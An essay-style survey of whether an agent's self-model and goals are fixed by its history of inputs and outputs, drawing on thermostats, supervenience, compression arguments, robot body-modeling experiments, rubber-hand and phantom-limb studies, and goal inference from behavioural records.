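# Whether an agent's self-model and intentionality are fixed by its history of inputs and outputs

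## The claim and how a case can test it

An agent is a system that takes in information and acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Many agents seem to have beliefs and goals, and some also have a model of themselves. Philosophers disagree about what determines an agent's beliefs, goals and self-model. Some hold that its history of inputs and outputs fixes these and everything else about its mind. Others hold that two agents with exactly the same history could still differ in what they think about, what they want or what they take themselves to be.

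"History" has at least three meanings in this dispute, and an objection that succeeds against one often fails against the others. A thermostat is simple enough to illustrate all three.

### Three readings of history

Take a thermostat that gets one reading a minute from its sensor, either "cold" (below 20°C) or "warm", and then switches the boiler on or off. Five minutes of its working life might look like this:

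| Minute | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | boiler on |
| 2 | cold | boiler on |
| 3 | warm | boiler off |
| 4 | cold | boiler on |
| 5 | warm | boiler off |

A list of this kind is the agent's *recorded history*, the actual sequence of inputs and outputs it has had so far. It has no entry for a sequence of readings the thermostat never received.

An agent's *behaviour profile* is what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs and outputs, including those that never occur. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. Where chance plays a part, the profile gives probabilities of outputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) is a mathematical treatment of when one can describe a system as having goals and beliefs. It assumes an observer who has the policy, and so knows how the system would behave on any run of inputs, rather than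 only how it behaved on one.

Another thermostat works like the plain one but has a safety cut-out. After three cold readings in a row it switches the boiler off, in case the sensor has stuck, and keeps it off until a warm reading arrives. Given the five readings in the table, it produces the same five outputs as the plain one, because the table never has three cold readings in a row. So the two thermostats share a recorded history but differ in behaviour profile. With two possible readings a minute, there are 62 possible sequences of one to five readings. The table covers five of them (the first minute, the first two minutes, and so on). The thermostats' outputs differ after the seven sequences that end with three or more cold readings, none of which is among the five covered.

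Agents with the same profile can also have different records. Two plain thermostats, one in a greenhouse and one in a cellar, have the same profile but will soon have different records. If an agent has memory, its profile can change over time. For example, a cut-out thermostat that has just had two cold readings is closer to cutting out than a fresh one. McGregor and colleagues handle this by letting each input and output turn the policy into a new policy, so the starting profile and the record since then together determine the present profile.

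An agent's *causal past* consists of the sources of its inputs and the evolution, learning or design that formed it. In *True Believers*, an essay on what it takes to have beliefs, Dennett (1981) points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose one such mechanism is installed in a room and another on a tank, and each receives only "low" and "high" signals. Both could receive the sequence low, low, high, low, high and respond identically. Their records and profiles would then be the same, but their causal pasts would differ, because one mechanism's signals came from air and the other's from water, and an engineer may have built one for heating and the other for plumbing.

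Writers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor and colleagues report that some count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that such devices only behave, in some ways, as if they were. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of wanting and thinking should bring together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers, as when an animal seeks food in many different ways. A thermostat would seem to fail this condition, because its switching has one simple mechanical explanation. The three readings of history still apply to it, in the same way as they apply to agents that everyone agrees have minds.

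### Content, goals and self-models

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* treats it as the power of minds to represent objects, properties and situations. The term does not mean doing something on purpose, so a belief about dinosaurs has intentionality even if the believer doesn't intend anything. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, found the relation odd because, unlike kissing, it can involve something that doesn't exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina.

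The *content* of a mental state is what it represents. Mistakes are possible because content can differ from what is in front of the agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper caused the state and is what the state was aimed at, but the state's content is *cat*. A theory that ties content to history therefore needs a better rule than "a state is about whatever produced it", which would imply that the person made no mistake.

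A *goal* is also a kind of content. Philosophers distinguish descriptive states, which are like beliefs, from directive states, which are like desires. Most work on the subject has gone into descriptive states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The belief that the room is at 20°C and the desire that it be at 20°C have the same content, but if the room is cold, the belief is false and the desire is only unsatisfied. An agent's goal is the content of a directive state, or what would have to come about for the state to be satisfied.

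A *self-model* is an agent's internal representation of its own body, abilities, states or character, which it can use to predict and act. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, build on Craik's idea and show how simple a self-representation can be. A rat that plans a route through a maze has to represent its present location on its mental map to know where the route starts, but it need not be able to imagine itself anywhere else. People need something similar for ordinary errands. To keep a dental appointment, Liz Taylor must know that she is Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April, as well as that Liz Taylor is due at noon on 1 April.

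The rat's representations of the maze and of its own position are both about something, and both can be wrong. A self-model is therefore a special case of content, in which an agent represents itself. If history fixes all content, it fixes the content of self-models. But a case in which history leaves open whether a thought is about air or water would not show that it leaves open what an agent takes its own body to be. Since a self-model is internal by definition, history might also leave open whether an agent has one at all. Two agents might produce the same outputs even though only one of them uses a self-model.

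### What "fixed by" means

A is *fixed by* B if no two agents can differ in A without differing in B. Philosophers call this supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The arrangement of the molecules fixes the painting's shapes and colours, so the copy must share them, but it can differ from the original in price and painter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes the same relation as determination, where B determines A if sameness in B implies sameness in A.

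Under this definition, the claim is that no two agents can differ in mind without differing in history, so a single pair alike in history but different in mind would refute it. Any number of pairs alike in both would fail to prove it, since the next pair might be an exception. A refuting pair need not exist, because the claim is about what is possible, and an imagined pair is enough if it really is possible. The kind of possibility required depends on how strong a claim the defender is making. Someone who claims only that the laws of nature rule out such a pair can set aside an example that would break those laws.

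The thermostats show how a case can count against one reading of history but not another. Suppose the cut-out thermostat's running count of cold readings is, in a rudimentary way, about its own sensor, and the plain thermostat has no state about itself. Then the pair refutes the claim that recorded history fixes self-models, but not the claim that the behaviour profile fixes them, because the two profiles differ. Now suppose the mechanism in the room has a state about air and its twin on the tank has a state about water. That pair would count against the claims about recorded history and the behaviour profile, but not the claim about the causal past. Refuting the claim that all three together fix the mind would require a pair alike in all three.

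A defender can reject any such pair as a counterexample by denying that it is possible, that the two agents have matching histories, or that they differ in mind. The last denial is easy to make about thermostats, since one can say that neither has a mind, and harder to make about people, though pairs of people are also much harder to match. Dennett argues that the thermostat can be moved so easily from room to tank only because it has so few links to the world. As it gains an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel, the same mechanism works in fewer and fewer other places. Eventually, he says, only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

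Fixing is different from causing. The volume and surface area of a perfect sphere fix each other, but neither causes the other. A cause also need not fix its effect. A cold reading causes the plain thermostat to switch the boiler on, but a cut-out thermostat can get the same reading and switch it off. Hardly anyone denies that experience causes beliefs, but the claim that two agents with the same experience and the same behaviour must have the same beliefs is much stronger.

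Behaviour can be good evidence of a person's beliefs without fixing what they are. It is usually the best evidence anyone else has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* describes the step from there to the view that believing *consists in* behaviour as short and in some ways appealing. That view is still a further claim. The two thermostats agree after 55 of the 62 possible sequences, so watching one is a decent guide to the other, but it gives the wrong answer after the remaining seven.

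A claim of this form could be true without explaining why it holds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes supervenience as a pattern of covariation and reports early critics' worry that it might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself. If minds never differed without a difference in history, that might be because a mind consists only of the agent's history, or because mind and history both depend on the agent's inner workings.

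### Four views of what fixes the mind

Psychological *behaviourism*, best known from B. F. Skinner's version, explains what people and animals do by stimuli, responses and past learning, so it relies on the recorded history. Analytical behaviourism, which many readers find in Gilbert Ryle, treats a statement about someone's beliefs as a statement about what that person would tend to do in various situations, so it relies on the behaviour profile.

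The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) defines *functionalism* as the view that a mental state is identified by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Most functionalists therefore think that an agent's record of inputs and outputs and its behaviour profile are not enough to determine its mental states, and they deny that a machine that answers from a stored table of replies has a mind. A minority accept *input-output functionalism*, which holds that systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way have the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. This position relies on the behaviour profile, and Pelczar defends a version of it in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*.

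*Interpretivism* is Dennett's view that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The view relies chiefly on the behaviour profile, but Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs also draws on the system's past. The rule is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience so far has made available.

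*Teleosemantics* holds that a state's content depends on its function. Most versions define that function as what evolution or learning selected the state to do, so they make content depend on the causal past. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says such theories have an advantage in explaining error but are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on history. This consequence is hardest to accept in the case of a duplicate that is physically identical to a person but has no past.

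### Where the agent ends

All of these views need a line between agent and world, since without one there are no inputs or outputs to list, and someone has to choose where to draw it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which could be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Pelczar draws the line around the brain, so the sensory neurons are the input surface and the rest of the body belongs to the environment. A behaviourist would ordinarily draw it at the skin.

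The choice of where to draw the line affects which pairs of agents count as alike. If the line is at the wire, the mechanism in the room and the mechanism on the tank have the same inputs. If the line moves outward to include the sensors, part of what was causal past becomes input, and one agent has a record of air temperatures while the other has a record of water levels. They no longer share a recorded history, so the pair can't test whether recorded history fixes content.

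Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices of this sort, including choices about what counts as a meaningful goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Dennett's position on belief suggests a middle way. He holds that an observer may choose whether to treat a system as a rational agent, but that how well the resulting predictions succeed is a matter of objective fact. One could say the same of the boundary. Anyone may draw it where they like, but whether two agents match across it is then a question of fact, provided it is drawn in the same place for both.

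## A robot that works out its own body, and people who feel limbs they never had

According to an argument from computer science, any agent that efficiently stores its record of inputs and outputs will end up with an internal code for itself. This seems to support the claim that recorded history fixes an agent's self-model. Roboticists have built machines that work out the shape of their bodies from a record of movements and sensor readings, and psychologists have found that infants and adults use similar records to tell what belongs to them. But some people born without a limb feel one anyway, and it is hard to see how they could have learned this from their own record.

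### The compression argument

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent that keeps its entire record of actions and sensory inputs. He thinks a brain has room for this. A human life rarely lasts much longer than 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and half of a brain's storage could hold about 10⁵ bits for each of them, roughly what a film of reasonable resolution needs. The argument then has four steps:

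1. The agent has a reason to compress its record, that is, to find a shorter description from which it can recover the original. Regularities that shorten a description of the past usually help to predict the future.
2. An efficient compressor gives a short internal code to anything that recurs often. The sun comes up every day, so a code for *daylight* saves space.
3. One thing takes part in all of the agent's actions and inputs, namely the agent.
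4. So a compressor that has to encode the whole record will profit from a code for the agent.

He adds that one could call the agent self-aware, or conscious, whenever it is using this code. The argument for a self-model doesn't depend on this much bigger claim. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) had already written that the agent's stored data "anchors all it will ever know about itself".

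The move from step 3 to step 4 needs more argument. Gravity also takes part in everything a walking robot does, but because it never varies, the compressor doesn't need a code for it that it uses again and again. A code that takes *c* bits to define and saves *s* bits at each of *n* uses shortens the record only when *ns* > *c*. The agent is a good candidate for such a code because so many parts of the record vary together with it. When a robot's arm moves, the command, the felt angle of the joint and the picture of the arm all change together.

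Whether an efficient compressor would include a rule for the thermostat's behavior depends on the length of the record. The five-minute record has five inputs and five outputs of one bit each. The rule "on after cold, off after warm" makes the outputs redundant, but that saves only five bits, probably fewer than the rule takes to write down. Over a year of readings, the same rule would save about 525,000 bits, so an efficient compressor would include it. Because the rule describes how the thermostat behaves, it is already a crude code for the agent.

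Even with a long record, the agent might not form a single code for itself. Its compressor could use separate, unconnected codes for the arm, the hum of the motors and the tilt of the camera. Real compressors also fall short of the ideal because, as Schmidhuber points out, no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces given data. So two robots could have exactly the same record, but if one stores it raw and the other compresses it into a model that includes itself, only the second has a self-model.

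That pair seems plainly possible, so the argument doesn't show that recorded history fixes self-models. It supports the weaker conclusion that a long record usually contains enough structure for a capable learner to build a self-model. Defending the stronger conclusion by counting the method of compression along with the record would bring in the causal past, because the method comes from design or evolution.

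It is also unclear whether the code would be *about* the agent. A state that is about something can be mistaken about it. The theory of compression compares codes only by the number of bits they save, so it gives grounds for calling one code less efficient than another, but not for calling it mistaken.

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, built a small program in which one can see the difficulty. It plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and nobody tells it which byte gives the position of its own paddle. The program takes the tenth of the bytes that change most and tests how much its last action helps to predict each of them. The measure is called pointwise mutual information:

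PMI = log₂ [ P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) ]

Here *w* is the value of the byte and *a* is the action. Suppose the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put equally often. Without the action, the program can predict the next position with probability 1/3. With the action, that probability rises to nearly 1, so the PMI is about log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The PMI for the opponent's paddle is about zero. The program counts a byte as part of the self if its average PMI is at least 1 bit, meaning that knowing the action at least doubles the probability of a correct prediction. It then uses those bytes to choose its moves. After 50,000 games it averaged 50 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for a human baseline, but it lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 3 for the human baseline.

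The two researchers expect the objection that this is "mere agent localization" and not a distinction between self and world. They reply that a Pong player is little more than a paddle, so nothing else in the input could plausibly be the self. That seems right for Pong, but the test picks out whatever the agent controls, which in richer settings is often something other than the agent. A drone pilot's commands predict the drone's position well, but the pilot doesn't consider the drone part of their body. The paddle code could equally represent the agent or an object the agent controls, and the program would play the same way in either case.

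### A robot with four legs

When a self-model is a model of a body, engineers can check it by measuring the body. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, describes a robot that had to find out how its own parts fit together. The robot had a rectangular trunk and four legs, each with an upper and a lower part. It moved, then searched for a simulated body that would have produced the same sensor readings.

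The robot's designers gave it a physics simulator, the shape of its trunk and the information that it had eight other parts, all solid cylinders. Each candidate body was a table with one row for each of these eight parts, listing the earlier part it attached to, which of four sides it attached on, which of six ways its hinge turned, and its length, from 1 to 20 cm. Leaving lengths aside, there are 8! × 4⁸ × 6⁸ such tables, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, though many describe equivalent bodies. The tables could describe the real robot, but not a body with nine limb parts or a flexible spine.

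To score a candidate, the program put the simulated body through the same movement as the real one and added up the differences:

e = v + Σ |touch − touch′| + Σ |tilt − tilt′| + 10 |clearance − clearance′|

The primes mark the simulated body. Touch records whether each of the four feet is on the ground, tilt is the trunk's sideways and forward lean in degrees, and clearance is the height of the belly in metres, multiplied by ten because it would otherwise barely affect the score. The term *v* is the speed at which the simulated body is still moving when time runs out, which penalises bodies that don't come to rest. Once the robot has made several movements, a candidate's score is its worst score on any of them, so many good matches can't make up for one bad mismatch. An evolutionary search then keeps and varies the candidates with the lowest scores. With nine random poses, one run in ten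 got all 12 features of the layout right.

The team's best-known experiments with the robot, from 2006, used only the tilt readings to build models, but chose the movements more cleverly. After a first random movement, the program found 15 candidate bodies that explained the readings so far. It then looked for the movement for which the candidates' predicted readings differed most. If one candidate would tip to the left and another to the right, the robot's actual tilt would count against at least one of them. The robot made that movement, the program revised the candidates, and the cycle repeated until the robot had made 16 movements in all.

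The researchers compared this with two simpler methods that also used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. They ran each method 30 times before the damage described below and 30 times after it.

| Method | Runs with the right layout | Mean error before damage | Mean error in leg length after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
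| Movements chosen to make candidates disagree | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

The team used the best model to plan a forward gait in simulation. With this gait, the real robot moved forward, though not exactly as the model predicted. They then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 cm long. The program started again from its best model, this time keeping the layout of the parts and changing only their sizes. It found the shortened leg, and the robot used the revised model to work out a different gait and move forward again.

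The method is useful because a short record is compatible with more than one body, so the 15 candidates disagree about what the next movement would do. At that stage, two identical robots could share a recorded history but adopt different candidates, and so have different self-models. Like the plain and cut-out thermostats, they would also differ in behaviour profile, because the candidates lead to different movements and gaits. The pair therefore counts only against the claim that recorded history fixes the self-model.

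A longer record would probably help a lot, but 17 of the 30 runs with chosen movements still ended with the wrong layout. Some of those runs may have failed because the search never found the right body, even though the record might have favoured it. The robot could not tell whether the search or the record was at fault, because it could not compare its model with its body directly. It could measure how far its candidate models disagreed, but this was only a moderate guide to how wrong they were, with a rank correlation of 0.425.

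### Robots that learn from pictures of themselves

Cameras supply far more data. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a neural network on 7,888 random poses of a robot arm, each recorded as joint angles and a three-dimensional scan from five depth cameras. Given any joint angles and point in space, the network predicts whether the arm would occupy that point. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, the researchers used it to plan 95 paths around an obstacle. It predicted that all 95 would be free of collisions, and 92 were. When the researchers unplugged a motor, they could identify the stuck joint by using the model to find the joint angles that matched the arm's new appearance.

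Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera, a setup they compare to a person looking in a mirror. They still helped the robot pick out its own body by painting the arm black and blue and putting it in front of a plain background, so that a colour filter could isolate its pixels. They also built the rotation of the first two joints into the network's input. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the same method under realistic conditions and adds steps to remove noise and separate the robot from clutter, because the original relies on clean outlines.

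When a colour filter picks out the arm, the system has already been given the information about which thing in the picture is the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that go on learning after deployment, observes that earlier visual self-models were built on the assumption that this was known. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without that assumption in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Their humanoid has 29 joints and shares the scene with either a person or a second robot of the same make. A separate program outlines the two bodies, but nothing labels either one as the robot's own.

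The system learns to tell whether a picture and a set of the robot's joint angles come from the same moment. If they do, the angles should match one of the two outlines in the picture; if they don't, the angles will usually match neither. In learning this, the system also learns which outline matches. It chose the right body in 99.69% of test frames with a person and 99.50% of simulated frames with an identical robot. Given the same images and joint angles, two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

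The researchers then trained a model of the robot's shape on the chosen outlines. The predicted and true outlines overlapped by 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as when the researchers supplied the correct outlines. When they swapped in the other body's outline half the time, the overlap fell to 0.107. Using the learned model, the real robot touched a small lamp or came close enough to light it in 44 of 50 attempts.

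This is probably the closest a robot has come to finding itself in its own record. But the method equates the self with the visible body whose movements match the joint readings. If the second robot copied every movement perfectly, both outlines would match, and the method couldn't tell from the record which body was the robot's own, because it ignores where each one stands in the picture. There would still be a fact about which body it was, fixed by the causal past, because the joint readings came from only one of the two.

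A further experiment bears on whether such models are about the body or only good at prediction. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compares two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. One had learned the axes from pictures, the other from measurements of how the hand moved. They reproduced pictures of the arm almost equally well, differing by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. But the model with axes learned from pictures misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average, and the other by 2.49 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored higher on image quality, although neither model of the arm had changed.

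One section of that arm is a nearly uniform cylinder, which looks much the same however far it turns about its own axis. Pictures alone therefore gave little evidence of whether it was turning, and the researchers had to supply extra information about it. A robot that received only pictures could believe that the cylinder turns or that it doesn't, with almost the same record of inputs and outputs. If the robot also received measurements of the hand, the records for the two possible bodies would differ. So how far a record determines a robot's self-model depends on the robot's sensors, which its designers choose.

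The 34 mm error also suggests that a self-model can be about more than the data it predicts. If the picture-trained model were only about pictures, it would have made hardly any mistakes. It is badly wrong as a model of joints, which is how engineers treat it when they use it to move the arm, and its mistakes show in that movement. A teleosemanticist would say that guiding the arm is the model's function. An interpretivist could point to the arm's behaviour in a reaching test, where it missed its targets by 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other. Both explanations depend on more than how well the model fits the recorded pictures.

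Designers also tend to supply the range of bodies a robot can consider. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) cut, melted and glued the soft actuators of a robotic wrist, which adapted within seconds and reduced the error of its force predictions by 90%. Before training the system, they had listed 54 places where an actuator could be damaged. The walking robot in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses only a motion sensor to identify lost limbs, by simulating a set of probable kinds of damage and comparing the results.

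A language model already knows of many kinds of body it might have, because its training described them. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot and asked it repeatedly, over three and a half minutes, what sort of thing it was. Its first answer was a "static sensing unit", and later ones described a mobile indoor robot. A second language model scored the answers, which averaged 3.27 out of 5. Without the camera the average fell to 1.66, and the model usually identified itself as a hovering inspection drone. The remaining sensor readings fitted several kinds of machine, and the model's training, which is part of its causal past, evidently made a drone seem the most likely.

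### Infants and rubber hands

Infants seem to solve a version of the humanoid's problem in a similar way. Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson (1985) showed five-month-olds a live video of their own legs beside a video of legs that moved differently, such as another infant's. The infants looked longer at the video that did not match their movements, even when they could not see their own legs directly, so they must have compared the video with what they felt. Some three-month-olds looked mostly at the live video, and others mostly at the other one. Looking longer at either video shows that an infant can tell them apart, but not that the infant thinks of the live legs as its own.

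Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos (1997) tested newborns within 24 hours of birth. Newborns root, turning their heads and opening their mouths, when something touches their cheek. Those in the study rooted almost three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek as when their own hand happened to brush it. They may have told the difference because they felt their own touch in both the hand and the cheek.

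A newborn a few hours old already has a record to learn from, which began in the womb. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, report that fetuses start to move at seven or eight weeks, that touch is the first sense to develop, and that fetuses often touch their own mouths and feet. Genetic factors also help to lay out the brain's map of the body's surface, in which adjacent body parts are mostly next to each other, before experience refines it. An infant's ability to tell itself apart from other things could therefore come from its record, from evolution or from both, and these studies don't separate them.

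In adults, a few minutes of unusual input can change the body model. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (1998) sat ten people at a table with the left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-size rubber hand in view. They stroked both hands with small brushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. After ten minutes, participants tended to report that they felt the touch where they saw it, and often that the rubber hand seemed to be their own. In a further test, participants had up to 30 minutes of stroking and then, with their eyes closed, ran the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left. They missed in the direction of the rubber hand, and those who reported a longer illusion missed by more. The effect was much weaker when the brushes were out of time.

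So two sessions that differ mainly in the timing of the strokes lead to different body models, as we would expect if the model depends on the record. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings for movement. A hand that moves in time with a person's own hand can come to feel like theirs, even without any touch.

However, Manos Tsakiris and Patrick Haggard (2005) found that well-timed stroking did not shift the felt position of the hand towards a wooden stick, or towards a rubber hand turned to an unnatural angle. The brain seems to treat only some objects as possible hands, much as the four-legged robot considered only bodies with eight limb parts. People might learn this restriction from a lifetime of having hands, or they might be born with it.

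Participants in these experiments know that the hand is rubber. The body model that guides their reaching can disagree with what they believe they are made of. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common distinction between a *body schema*, which guides action, and a *body image*, which includes what a person perceives and believes about their body. "What an agent takes itself to be" can mean either, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. Neither covers a person's knowledge of their own attitudes and choices.

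### Phantom limbs without a lost limb

Most people who lose an arm or a leg continue to feel it, and their history can explain this, since the limb supplied years of sensations. That can't explain phantom limbs in people who never had the limb. Ronald Melzack and colleagues (1997) studied 76 people born without all or part of a limb and 49 who had lost one before the age of six. Fifteen people in the first group (20%) and 26 in the second (about half) reported a phantom limb. Melzack took this as support for his view that the brain has an inherited network representing the whole body, which experience only modifies.

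These figures rely on people's reports of their sensations, and some people may have been describing something they had imagined. Peter Brugger and colleagues (2000) looked for other evidence in A.Z., a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms and legs and had felt phantoms of them for as long as she could remember. She rated how vivid each part felt on a seven-point scale, and her ratings were consistent across sessions. When she moved her phantom hands in a brain scanner, activity appeared in premotor and parietal areas, which help plan and guide movement, but not in the primary areas for sensation and movement. Magnetic pulses to the sensorimotor cortex on one side of her brain produced sensations in the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side of her body. The researchers concluded that the brain can represent body parts that have never developed. A.Z. is a single case, but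 these results make it hard to dismiss her reports as imagined.

A.Z.'s record may still have supplied the model. It included no input from fingers of her own, but it had plenty of other input. People born with one hand could base a phantom on the hand they have, since the two sides of the body are mirror images and the brain coordinates them closely. This could explain many of the cases in Melzack's group, but not A.Z.'s phantom hands, because she was born with neither hand. She did have upper arms, whose movements would normally carry a forearm and hand along with them, and she had seen other people use their hands all her life.

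The infant studies raise a difficulty for the appeal to other people's hands. If infants identify their own limbs by the match between what they see and what they feel, they ought to treat other people's hands as *not* theirs, because those hands move at the wrong times. The humanoid robot learned to exclude the other body for this reason. People must therefore have some way to take the general layout of a body from others while still telling those bodies apart from their own. If they do this through an inherited ability to map other bodies onto their own, the reply reintroduces the causal past it was meant to make unnecessary. If they learn the mapping, the reply needs an account of how A.Z. learned it for hands.

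Seeing hands is also not enough to produce a phantom. In Melzack's group, four out of five people born without a limb reported no phantom, though nearly all of them must have seen other people's limbs every day. Marco Funk, Maggie Shiffrar and Peter Brugger (2005) compared two people born without arms, one with phantoms and one without. They showed both people alternating pictures of an arm in two positions, which people see as a single moving arm. When the pictures alternate slowly, people with arms see the arm take a path that a real arm could take, even if a shorter, impossible path is available. The person with phantoms saw this too, but the person without them did not. Both had presumably seen many arms, so some other difference between them seems to have affected how they saw the pictures.

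These cases make it easier to believe that two people could have the same recorded history but different self-models, though none is a strict counterexample, because no two people have the same record from the womb onwards. If genes contribute to the body model, as Melzack thought, two people could in principle receive the same inputs and respond in the same way so far, yet differ in whether they feel a hand. Someone who thinks the behaviour profile fixes the self-model could reply that the two would eventually give different answers when asked what they feel. The case is no objection to the view that the causal past fixes the self-model, because that past includes the inherited difference.

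A person born both blind and without hands would be a better test, because sight could not have supplied the model. The test would still be imperfect, because other people would have picked up, fed and dressed the child, who would have felt the shape and movement of their hands many times a day.

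## A game-playing agent whose past fits two goals

Engineers can check a robot's model of its body by measuring the body, but they can't check a goal that way because what an agent is aiming at may never come about. They can look instead at the agent's record of inputs and outputs. Several researchers have argued that this record is the source of the agent's goals as well as evidence of them. That argument is harder to defend when one record fits two goals. Researchers produced such a case in 2021 with a simple video game, and the philosopher Saul Kripke had argued in 1982 that every finite record is like this.

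### From a record to a goal

The proposal has several strengths. Someone who has watched a neighbour load fishing rods into a car every Saturday for ten years knows that the neighbour wants to go fishing. People sometimes learn their own goals in the same way, as when a law student notices that she spends every free hour in a carpentry workshop. And if goals come from the record, nobody has to explain who put them there at the start.

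For *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (2015), Botelho, Nunes and colleagues wrote a program that starts with no notion of a goal and acquires one by observing itself. Its sensors detect facts, such as block A being on block B, and its own actions, such as moving A. From these it learns what each action requires and changes, and which facts must come before others. It also learns a set of facts that its behaviour could be described as striving to make true, and stores it as its goal. It can then explain an earlier action by its contribution to the goal.

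The researchers accept that the program may only behave *as if* it had a goal, since rules that mention no goal could produce everything it does. They add that some programs can't interpret themselves as having a goal, while others can, but doing so doesn't change their behavior. So two programs could move the same blocks in the same order while only one takes itself to have a goal, just as two robots could have the same record while only one builds a model of itself.

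In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) leaves interpretation to an observer. On her account, behaviour is goal-directed when many different starting states lead to a few final ones. If a robot is equally likely to start on any of 64 squares and always finishes on the same one, uncertainty about its position falls from 6 bits to zero, and an observer can call that square its goal. The observer needs more than one run, because a car that reaches a car park once may not be steering itself there.

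The observer must also decide what to count as the agent. Samengo imagines a gas in two connected chambers, with a demon at the door who lets molecules through in only one direction. Someone who tracks the gas alone can predict it well by supposing it wants to shrink into one chamber. Someone who also tracks the demon's memory, which keeps a trace of where each molecule started, finds that no information has disappeared and has no reason to speak of a goal.

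She argues that brains attribute goals because doing so is an efficient way to predict things. "The dog wants to bury the bone" replaces an impossibly long description of the dog's neurons. The self is the special case in which the observer and the thing observed are the same. This is close to Schmidhuber's argument about compression, except that his argument uses a code for the agent where hers uses a goal. But a final state has many features, and the rule doesn't determine which of them is the goal. A robot that always finishes on the same square might also always finish next to its charger.

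Akira Pyinya's posts on the forum LessWrong tie goals more closely to an agent's history. *Beyond Rewards and Values* introduces the theory behind them, Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), as a model of an agent that receives no rewards and acts in the same way as examples of right action. *ACI #3: The Origin of Goals and Utility* derives goals from this idea. It writes the agent's history as x₁y₁x₂y₂…, where each *x* is an input and each *y* an output. A judgement function *J* assigns a history the value 1 if the agent was doing the right thing and 0 if it wasn't. A *precedent* is a history that has the value 1 at every stage. The agent's goal is the possible continuation of its history with the highest probability of also getting a 1.

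The post then argues that this future is the most probable continuation of the precedent, so setting a goal is the same task as predicting a sequence. It predicts with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof has a gap, so the result is better treated as a proposal than as a theorem. The proof assumes that adding the judgements to a sequence subtracts a fixed amount from the sequence's probability. But in Solomonoff induction, a fixed addition to the length of a program *multiplies* the probability by a fixed factor, and that factor would cancel out, leaving every continuation equally good.

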